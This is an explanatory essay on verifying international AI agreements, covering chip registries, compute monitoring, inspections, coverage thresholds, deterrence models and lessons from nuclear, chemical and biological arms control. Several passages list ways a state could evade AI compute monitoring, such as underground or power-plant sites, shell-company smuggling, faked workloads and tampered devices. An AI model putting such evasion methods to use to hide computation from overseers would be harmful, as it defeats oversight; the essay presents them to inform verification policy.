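# Does verification of international AI agreements work only at near-complete coverage?

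## What a verified AI agreement would have to check

International AI agreements are commitments between states about how they, and the companies on their territory, may develop or use artificial intelligence. Verification is how each party checks whether the others are keeping to the terms. Without it, a state that holds back its own developers while a rival's carry on may lose a strategic lead and gain little safety. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason states may refuse to limit AI at all unless they can check on one another.

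### What states have proposed and what they have agreed

The proposals differ mainly in how much they forbid. The lightest is advance notice, as described in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A developer tells its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the computing power confirms the notice before it opens access. The scheme would cover only large projects at first, though it could grow into a licensing system. A cap is stricter. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide ban on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. A slowdown would let such a limit rise on an agreed timetable.

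The strictest kind of agreement would be a halt, as proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and prohibit research leading toward AI far beyond human ability. Current, safe applications would stay in use. Some proposed rules don't limit a quantity. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test a model for the help it offers in building weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely.

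As of December 2026, no agreement between states does any of this, and none gives one state the right to check another's data centers. The United States and China have so far only talked. Their governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described that statement as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. In September 2026 they added a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed from the Chinese side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

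Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to US Treasury Secretary Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would work.

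The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is written as a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on computation. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In mid-2026 the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed a May ratification by the European Union but no date of entry into force.

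Researchers have made more progress on verification than diplomats have. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could turn shared goals into claims that each can check. It also says that the verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Why the checks rest on chips

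An inspector cannot determine what an AI model is able to do by looking inside it. The UN board judges current techniques for studying a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party. Data and algorithms are also hard to control because anyone can copy them. Hardware is easier to control because of how developers make large models.

Developers build an AI model through a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. No single chip could finish a big run in a useful time, so developers use a cluster of many chips wired together to work on one job. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents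 (H100e) to add up different kinds. One H100e is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100e.

A verifier can roughly estimate how much hardware and power a large training run needs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the largest models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, but in practice a large run gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or roughly 290,000 days, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 29 days. With servers and cooling included, each chip draws something like 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw some 14 megawatts throughout the month, about as much as ten thousand American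 homes.

The largest runs have grown since. According to the UN board, training computation has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. If that pace held after 2024, the biggest runs of late 2026 would use between 1.6 and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each would occupy 100,000 H100e for one and a half to three months and draw around 140 megawatts. Few organisations own that much hardware, and a site that uses so much power and gives off so much heat is hard to overlook. Chip production is also concentrated, since one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, by the board's figure.

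This applies much more to large data centers than to small devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is close to this harder case.

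### Four instruments

A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who holds them and where. It works best if it starts at the factory. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting chip plants to establish how many chips they make, and using chips that automatically report their location. The registry will miss chips sold before it opened, unless their owners come forward, and chips from plants that inspectors don't know about. It will also miss clusters below the registration threshold, the size at which an agreement requires reporting. It does not record what a chip is computing.

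Monitoring computation supplies that information for the chips it reaches. Security features inside a chip can log its activity. External devices can intercept data passing between chips or measure their power use, and analysts can then compare the readings with what the operator declared. Much of this equipment does not exist yet in a form that would withstand a determined state, and experts disagree widely about whether it can be built. For mechanisms built into the hardware, the UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Even if it worked perfectly, equipment monitoring declared chips would not measure activity on undeclared ones.

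On-site inspectors can estimate the size of a data center and check whether its hardware follows the rules. At a developer's offices, they can interview staff and review training records. They cannot tell which program is running by looking at the servers, and Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to catch a forbidden training run. Routine inspections cover declared sites, while a challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a site that one party suspects, declared or not.

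Someone has to suspect cheating first, and for this states rely on national technical means, their ways of watching another state without its permission, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Infrared images can pick up the heat of a large computing site. To hide the heat, a cheater can put the site underground, pump its heat into a large body of water or build it inside a power plant. Monitoring can also produce a false alarm, a sign of cheating that points at a complying party, as when analysts mistake a hot factory that uses a lot of power for a hidden data center.

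Export-control enforcement targets chips in transit. Customs officers look for shipments that exceed what a region's known data centers could use, and banks can flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Smugglers evade these controls, often by using shell companies, and the controls don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. A developer can also use foreign hardware without importing it, by renting time in a data center abroad.

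States already use this instrument without an agreement. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under an American license is the H200, a second-tier model. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work by what it has to establish. For declared compute, the chips and data centers a party has reported, the verifier has to show that the reported uses comply with the agreement. It first confirms that models and their outputs came from the computation the operator described. It then confirms that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as total training compute below the cap or an acceptable result on a safety test.

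The verifier's remaining task is to show that there are no large undeclared uses. In known data centers, it has to account for all of the capacity, because an operator might report half of its work truthfully and run something forbidden on the other half. Elsewhere, it needs grounds for believing that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same job. A party could run a covert project, meaning a secret AI development effort, in either place.

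These tasks need different kinds of evidence. A verifier can examine a declared training run and partly repeat it to see whether the same model comes out. But even a thousand clean inspections of declared sites do little to rule out a hidden cluster. Production records help more, because the verifier can compare the number of chips made with the number registered. If factories made 10 million chips and the registry accounts for 9.5 million, the hidden stock can be no larger than half a million plus any chips missing from the factory records.

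Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. They propose six largely independent layers of checking: security features on the chip, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Once fully built, each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so the others could still work if one failed. Only the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. A cheater could probably circumvent the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of open problems. The paper also distinguishes compliance from safety, since proof that a run stayed below a given number of operations doesn't show that the number was the right limit.

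A few hidden chips in a university basement would break a strict rule but make no practical difference. Nuclear inspectors handle this problem by using the concept of a significant quantity. For AI, this would be the smallest amount of hidden compute that gives a cheater a meaningful advantage. Detection also has to be timely, which means discovering a violation early enough for the other parties to respond before the cheater benefits. Wasil and colleagues similarly ask for warning before a nation gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage.

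### Four meanings of coverage

Coverage is the share of what an agreement restricts that the verification system observes. It can refer to chips, computation, sites or states, and a coverage figure means little unless one knows which of these it refers to. Chip coverage is the fraction of the world's AI hardware whose owner and location the verifier knows. Computation coverage is the fraction of the work done on those chips that someone monitors. Site coverage is the fraction of sites that inspectors can visit, and state coverage is the fraction of governments that have accepted the rules.

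These measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical world with 10 million H100e, forty very large data centers of equal size in six countries hold 8 million, and 5,000 small sites hold the other 2 million, about 400 each. The six countries sign an agreement, register the forty large sites and open them to inspection, but have so far fitted monitoring devices in only ten. If all chips are equally busy, the regime covers 80% of chips, 20% of computation, less than 1% of sites, and about 3% of the 193 member states of the United Nations.

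None of the four percentages shows where the danger is. The unregistered 2 million H100e are two hundred times the size of the cluster that could have trained a leading 2024 model in a month. They would be awkward to use together if they were spread over 5,000 sites, but if they were all in one warehouse, they would be the largest cluster in that scenario. Chip coverage would be 80% in both cases. The verifier also knows where another 6 million H100e are but cannot see what they are being used for.

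An agreement could also have 190 member states and still miss most of the large data centers, if the three states that stay out own them. MIRI relies on this difference between membership and control of computing power to answer the objection that a halt would need every country in the world. It argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect violations without universal membership. That is plausible as long as outsiders cannot build a comparable supply of their own.

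The parties to an agreement want assurance, meaning reasonable confidence that the others are not committing a violation that matters. How assurance depends on coverage is an open question. It might grow roughly in proportion, with each additional cluster under observation making cheating harder and trust more reasonable. Or verification might be a threshold good, which brings little or no benefit until coverage reaches a certain level and most of its benefit once it does. If that level is close to 100%, a handful of hidden clusters or a working smuggling route could make all the other checks worthless.

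## The argument that a few gaps undo the whole

A state that wants to break a limit on AI doesn't need to hide half the world's chips. It needs enough for one project, and it will put that project where nobody is looking. The argument for a threshold close to 100% has four premises:

1. A violation that matters needs only a small share of the world's AI compute.
2. The party that succeeds may win a decisive and lasting advantage over the others.
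3. The others may discover the project too late to respond.
4. The cheater can tell where the gaps in coverage are.

By this argument, assurance stays near zero as long as one such project could fit in the gaps, however closely the verifier watches everything else.

All four premises are empirical, and any could be false. Engineers can estimate how much computation dangerous AI requires, though the estimate will change as algorithms improve. The premise that AI can give a state a decisive advantage rests on forecasts, because nobody has yet seen it happen. The time to discovery depends on intelligence services and on how fast a covert project advances. A cheater will know more about the verifier's blind spots in some checks than in others. Even if a gap is large enough to hide a covert project, a state may choose not to use it if the advantage would be modest or discovery would come early.

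Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) state the principle most clearly in *How to Catch a GPU*, where they argue that wherever anyone has enough capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. For hidden hardware, they consider the verifier's search successful only if no facility above the agreed size remains unknown. If inspectors can't find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". But they leave out what happens after detection, so their standard can establish whether a state could cheat but not whether the consequences of getting caught would deter it.

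Scott Alexander (2026) accepts part of this argument in *Introducing Plan A*. He thinks a proposed deal between the United States and China could work with monitoring technology that would take one to two years to get ready, but he expects such deals to stop working once a university's hardware can train a dangerous model. At that point "trustless deals become impossible", because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. A reader of a MIRI post raised the same worry about criminals, suggesting that a drug cartel could collect chips that no longer had a legal use and hire researchers whose work the agreement had banned.

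### Weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whoever pays for it. Economists usually assume that the amount available is the sum of what the members contribute, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes exceptions, including a weakest-link rule under which the amount equals the smallest contribution. If each landowner on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. *Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies the idea to states and describes a class of global public goods that depend on the states that contribute the least. Eradicating a disease is an example, since one country with an outbreak can reinfect the rest.

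A threshold public good, such as a bridge paid for by contributions, is slightly different. It needs only a certain total, so a rich contributor can make up for a poor one. Verification is more like the sea wall, because one country's openness can't substitute for another's. Even if the United States opened all of its data centers, Washington wouldn't feel safe until China opened its own.

The comparison fails because the motives differ. The landowner with the lowest wall gets flooded too, so he has a reason to build it up. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that weakest-link goods suffer much less from underprovision than ordinary ones. Experiments reported by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly supported the prediction that people free-ride least under this rule. A state with a covert AI project expects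 to gain from being the weak link, so the result doesn't apply to it. Smallpox is a poor guide for a similar reason. According to Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, and success depended on others helping them, but help won't persuade a government to give up a cluster it is hiding.

Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, under which the largest single effort determines the outcome, fits the cheater better. The rule tends to apply when there is "a single prize of overwhelming importance" and anyone's effort might secure it. In Hirshleifer's version the whole community enjoys the prize, but with AI the winner might keep it. The most advanced AI project, legal or secret, would determine the level of danger for everybody.

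These rules are extremes. Cornes (2007) analysed "weaker-link" goods, for which a low contribution does disproportionate harm but doesn't determine the result alone. Verification could be similar, with each gap reducing assurance by more than its size suggests without eliminating it. Determining which description fits requires quantitative estimates.

### How large a gap an agreement can tolerate

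Suppose the world has N chips, measured in H100e, and a violation that matters needs Q of them. Q corresponds to a significant quantity in nuclear safeguards. If the verifier observes a share c of the chips, (1 − c) × N remain unobserved. A covert project has enough chips for such a violation only if that number is at least Q. The unobserved share must therefore stay below Q/N, which means chip coverage must exceed 1 − Q/N.

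Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running. With a stock of 22 million and a Q of 1 million, the tolerable gap is 1/22, or 4.5%, so coverage must reach 95.5%. With a stock of 200 million, the same project would need a gap of only 0.5%, so coverage must reach 99.5%.

| H100e a violation needs | Chip coverage needed, stock of 22 million | Chip coverage needed, stock of 200 million |
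|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 million | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| 5 million | 77.3% | 97.5% |

The choice of Q matters a great deal, and it depends partly on how much time a cheater has. At the realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, 1 million H100e would take 29 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the training limit in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A cheater with a year could reach that limit with about 79,000 H100e, which would raise the coverage needed for a stock of 22 million to 99.6%. A verifier who usually discovers projects within a few months can therefore tolerate a bigger gap than one who takes years.

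Q also differs from the size at which an agreement starts to regulate. MIRI's draft treaty begins monitoring at 16 H100s and prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP. If Q were 16, inspectors could miss no more than 0.00007% of a stock of 22 million, a standard no inspectorate could meet. But 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that training limit, so the low monitoring threshold gives inspectors a margin.

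As the stock of chips grows, a fixed percentage of coverage leaves more chips unaccounted for. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, the stock would pass 200 million by the end of 2027. A verifier that always accounted for 98.5% of chips would miss 330,000 in a stock of 22 million and 3 million in a stock of 200 million. With Q at 1 million, the smaller gap would be too small for a covert project, while the larger would be enough for three. Better algorithms also raise the coverage needed, because they lower Q. If Q fell to 500,000, coverage of the larger stock would have to reach 99.75%.

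This assumes that the hidden stock grows with the total, but that growth is avoidable. MIRI expects that inspectors at the factories could track effectively all new chips once monitoring is in place. The hidden stock would then consist of old chips and shrink as they wore out. If 330,000 H100e were missing when an agreement began and no more disappeared, coverage would rise from 98.5% to 99.8% by the time the total stock reached 200 million, even if inspectors never found any of the missing chips. The number of new chips that go missing each year therefore matters more than the coverage percentage.

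Q could also grow with N. If the danger is that a cheater gets ahead of the legal projects, the cheater needs some fraction of the chips they have, so the tolerable percentage stays about the same as everyone expands. But if the danger is that a cheater reaches a particular capability, Q doesn't rise just because others own more chips. A halt is closer to the second case, because legal development stops while factories may keep producing chips.

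The first part of the coverage would be easy to get. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Koopmanschap and Barten note that public information links 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, about 78%, to an owner. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips, or 5%, roughly the gap that a Q of 1 million allows. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A real one would probably be much smaller, because to reach that size a single party would have to own all the missing chips and bring them together. The Q/N calculation also understates the risk in one way, because it assumes that nobody misuses the chips the verifier can see.

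### How much detection it takes to deter

A gap larger than Q makes cheating possible. Whether a state would try it depends on the risk of getting caught. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces game theorists' work on this question back to Dresher and Kuhn, who modelled arms-reduction treaties in which one side wants to cheat secretly and the other plans inspections.

Take a state that is deciding between compliance and a covert project. Let G be what it gains, compared with complying, if nobody detects the project in time. Let L be what it loses, again compared with complying, if somebody does. If p is the chance of timely detection, the project is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. That is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when

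p > G / (G + L).

If a would-be cheater stands to gain as much from success as it would lose from being caught, a detection chance above 50% deters it. If the loss is three times the gain, a chance above 25% is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must exceed 90%, and if it is ninety-nine times the loss, 99%. A verifier with many gaps can therefore still deter cheating when the stakes are ordinary, but only near-certain detection will stop a rational cheater when the prize is far larger than the penalty.

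People disagree about how decisive the prize would be. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives a reason for doubt: even an AI far more capable than humans would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. Governments can keep nuclear command systems off any network, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would invite retaliation. If that's right, G is large but limited.

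L is just as uncertain, because a penalty depends on the other parties' willingness to impose it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, contends that Washington is typically "loath to call out" an opponent's violations because that would endanger the agreement. If the other parties responded to only half of the violations they detected, and L equaled G, a cheater would break even on average even if detection were certain. MIRI, by contrast, expects that leaders who feared extinction would go as far as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. If that threat made L nine times G, a 10% chance of detection would deter cheating.

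Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigned payoffs to a pause between two rival countries. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught advancing ends up in the race. The gain from cheating undetected (G) is therefore 0.7, and the loss from being caught (L) is 1.5. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan concludes that "deterrence does not require near-certain detection".

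At that level, however, a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A 32% chance of failure is enough to deter a rival only if the rival calculates as the model assumes. A government that wants protection against a reckless rival has to reduce the chance of success itself. In Gan's example, reducing it to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and more than three times as much as the two countries would be willing to pay for.

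The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the value placed on strategic control. Changing that value has a smaller effect than the simple formula suggests. If control is worth a hundred times as much and everything else stays the same, the required chance of detection rises from 32% to about 70%, which is its ceiling. It stops there because a cheater also has more to lose when control is worth more. A country that keeps the agreement retains an equal share of control with a 10% risk of catastrophe, while one that gets caught has to compete for the same share in a race with a 40% risk. Raising the value of control pushes the requirement toward 100% only if the loss from getting caught doesn't grow too.

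Gan's results give more reason to worry about late discovery. The weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so two years into it a secret advance would take under six months. The verifier then needs about twice as much monitoring to keep the same 32%. If the countries start level and moving ahead is enough to be decisive, no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating, because the cheater wins before anyone can respond.

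### Why assurance might rise gradually

The opposing view is that assurance increases continuously with the chance of detection. One argument for it is that cheaters don't know where the gaps are. Suppose inspectors secretly choose to watch 60% of the sites where a hidden cluster might fit. A cheater who uses one site has a 60% chance of exposure. If the project needs three sites and discovering any one exposes it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. A cheater who has seen the list will use unwatched sites, and the chance falls to zero in both cases.

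The same reasoning applies to gaps in time. In the inspection game that *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises, an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the other side can cheat in at most one period. If there are three visits in ten months and the schedule is published, the cheater picks a month without a visit. If the inspector picks the months at random, any month the cheater chooses in advance has a 30% chance of a visit. But the cheater can count the visits and wait until the inspector has used them all, so the inspector has to be careful about when to use the last one.

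Secrecy about where the gaps are helps some checks more than others. A government knows exactly which chips it has left off a registry, but it can't know which of its engineers will talk to a foreign intelligence service or what a rival has learned by intercepting messages. The threshold argument is therefore strongest for an agreement that relies on declarations alone, and weaker when spies and whistleblowers add risks the cheater can't measure.

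Several weak checks can also make detection likely when combined. If six independent methods each had only a 30% chance of catching a project, the chance that all six would miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the combined detection rate would be 88%. That is far more than enough to deter cheating when the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, and slightly too little when the gain is nine times the loss. The combined rate would be lower if one trick could defeat several methods at once. For example, moving a cluster underground might hide it from both satellites and inspectors.

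Sceptics point out that a determined state could fake workloads or tamper with monitoring devices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) accepts that devices immune to such attacks don't exist yet, but argues that they are "not a prerequisite" for an agreement. Inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with access to staff messages, code and records of computing jobs. Chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data would help to reveal projects elsewhere. The article still expects these measures together to provide high confidence, and it doesn't claim that low coverage would be enough.

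MIRI accepts gaps more openly, although it wants the strictest agreement of all. Its post says "Some leakage is expected on both fronts", meaning chips and research. The author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would remain unmonitored, but warns that nobody knows. That whole range is tolerable if a dangerous project needs 1 million H100e, but if one needs only 100,000, the top of the range would supply five. MIRI is optimistic that the leakage would be too small for a serious effort, which assumes that Q is high.

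The other reason for optimism is that small projects are slow. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the deal that Alexander discusses, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips "couldn't keep pace" with the open ones. Alexander reports an estimate that a state hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If that holds, the verifier has years to find the project, and even a 20% chance of discovery each year gives an 89% chance within ten years.

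A better algorithm could shorten the decade. One reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the deal in full, argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, so a small group would be unlikely to find such a method. MIRI cites early research that gives the first reader some support, because it found that developers made about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Both figures could be right if a few innovations that need large clusters account for most of the progress. Alexander doesn't assume the slow pace will last. He wants the two countries to get what they need from the deal within a few decades, while dangerous training still requires more hardware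 than a university owns.

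## How much uncertainty arms control treaties have accepted

No major arms control treaty has let its members see everything the others were doing. Governments signed anyway, and some were harmed by activity they failed to detect. Their experience is the best evidence on whether verification has to be nearly complete.

### The standard of effective verification

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles. A week later Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks began, defended its inspection rules in a speech included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze wanted to be sure that the Soviets had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and that if they did, Washington would find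 out in time to respond. President Reagan called this effective verification. Under this standard, the treaty could still work even if a violation too small to matter went undetected.

Nitze admitted that nobody could guarantee the Soviets weren't hiding a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of such a guarantee, and Washington didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. But hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviets couldn't test them, train crews to fire them or keep up bases for them without the Americans noticing.

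The Soviets declared 650 SS-20 missiles, but a newspaper article in the same CIA file reported a fight inside the Pentagon, where some officials thought the treaty left Moscow a substantial covert force. Unnamed sources told the paper that the Defense Secretary had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate. What counts as militarily significant is a judgment, and a government that wants a treaty has a reason to set the threshold high.

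### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. It states in its safeguards glossary that it cannot provide absolute assurance, and aims for "credible assurances" instead. It uses the term "significant quantity" for roughly the amount of material with which nobody can rule out someone making a bomb. Its timeliness goals, listed in the glossary's 2001 edition, set how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing.

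| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

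The goals rest on pessimistic assumptions, for example that the cheater has already built and tested everything except the nuclear parts. Even so, a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish those parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back.

Inspectors don't measure every container either. They choose a detection probability, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%, and work out how many containers to check at random:

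n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the chance of missing the theft that inspectors will accept, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get one significant quantity. If a store has 100 containers with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each, a thief has to empty five. Inspectors must check 37 containers for a 90% chance of detecting the theft, 13 for a 50% chance, and five for a 20% chance. If each container held 8 kg, a thief would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 90 for a 90% chance. So 37% coverage can be enough or far too little, depending on how many items a cheater has to tamper with.

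The formula assumes that the measurements are accurate. When they aren't, they can also cause false alarms. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm at about 1% per test, so a thousand tests a year would produce about ten even if every state complied. Inspectors who sample from a list of containers will also miss any container that isn't on it.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air were easy to detect from abroad, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

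In 1960, the United States sought 20 on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Kennedy later wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the American figure had come down to between eight and ten, and by February 1963 the United States was asking for seven. The Soviets would not go above three. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev thought more than that would amount to spying. In April, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a news report from the time, described a proposed Western compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

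No scientist had calculated that three inspections a year were too few or that seven were enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both numbers political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. *Towards a Test Ban*, published in the Harvard Crimson in March 1963, argued that the difference had no "qualitative significance" for either country. Arithmetic supports that view. If instruments recorded a hundred ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. A quota that small is useful only if inspectors have other evidence about where to go.

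In July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three on-site inspections. Ten days later the negotiators had a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. Each side could check for the banned tests from its own territory.

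Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, credit the treaty with a large reduction in radioactive fallout but find that it did nothing to slow weapons development. The treaty allowed underground testing, which went on for three more decades. With the mushroom clouds gone, the public also lost interest in a complete ban. The disagreement over four inspections doesn't explain all of this. Kennedy won over the military by promising it a vigorous program of underground tests, so a complete ban might have failed in Washington even if Khrushchev had agreed to seven inspections.

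### Where the gaps proved serious

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. They missed a weapons program at sites Iraq had not declared. Baker, who later led the RAND paper on AI verification, concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that Iraq nearly got a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. The failure did less harm than it might have because the war interrupted the program.

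Before 1997, IAEA inspectors checked whether states' declarations were correct but had little power to check whether they were complete. The IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol that year to change this. States that accept it must report on activities such as uranium mining and fuel-cycle research, and inspectors can visit more places to resolve doubts. The IAEA later counted 136 states with a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, which is encouraging, although this finding can't account for undetected programs.

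The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its own germ-weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. The Soviets never used the weapons in a war, so the violation brought them no known military gain. But the case shows that a very large project can survive for years when outsiders must rely on intelligence alone and the work looks like ordinary research.

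Chemical weapons inspectors have much stronger powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, but none has ever done so. When Syria joined in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states helped to destroy. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017, which Syria denied. Inspectors had accounted for the whole declared stock, so the people killed by sarin died from chemicals that were missing from the declaration.

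### Where partial checks were enough

The first treaties to limit long-range nuclear missiles, in the 1970s, relied on satellites and other national technical means. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide forbidden activities from them. Satellite images showed how many missile silos there were, but not how many warheads were inside. In the 1980s an American general, John Chain, told the Senate that the Soviets had complied with "the large majority of the treaties", according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*.

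Critics thought this far too relaxed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations "often have been militarily significant", citing a new missile and a radar network. The clearest violation was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviets later admitted they should not have built. American satellites had spotted it, and it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

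Negotiators also wrote rules that reduced how much each side had to observe. A bomber can carry a varying number of cruise missiles, and inspectors can't watch every bomber. According to Nitze, the two sides therefore agreed to count each heavy bomber as carrying a fixed number of missiles for its type, regardless of how many were on board. An AI agreement could similarly cap the chips a country owns instead of the computation they perform.

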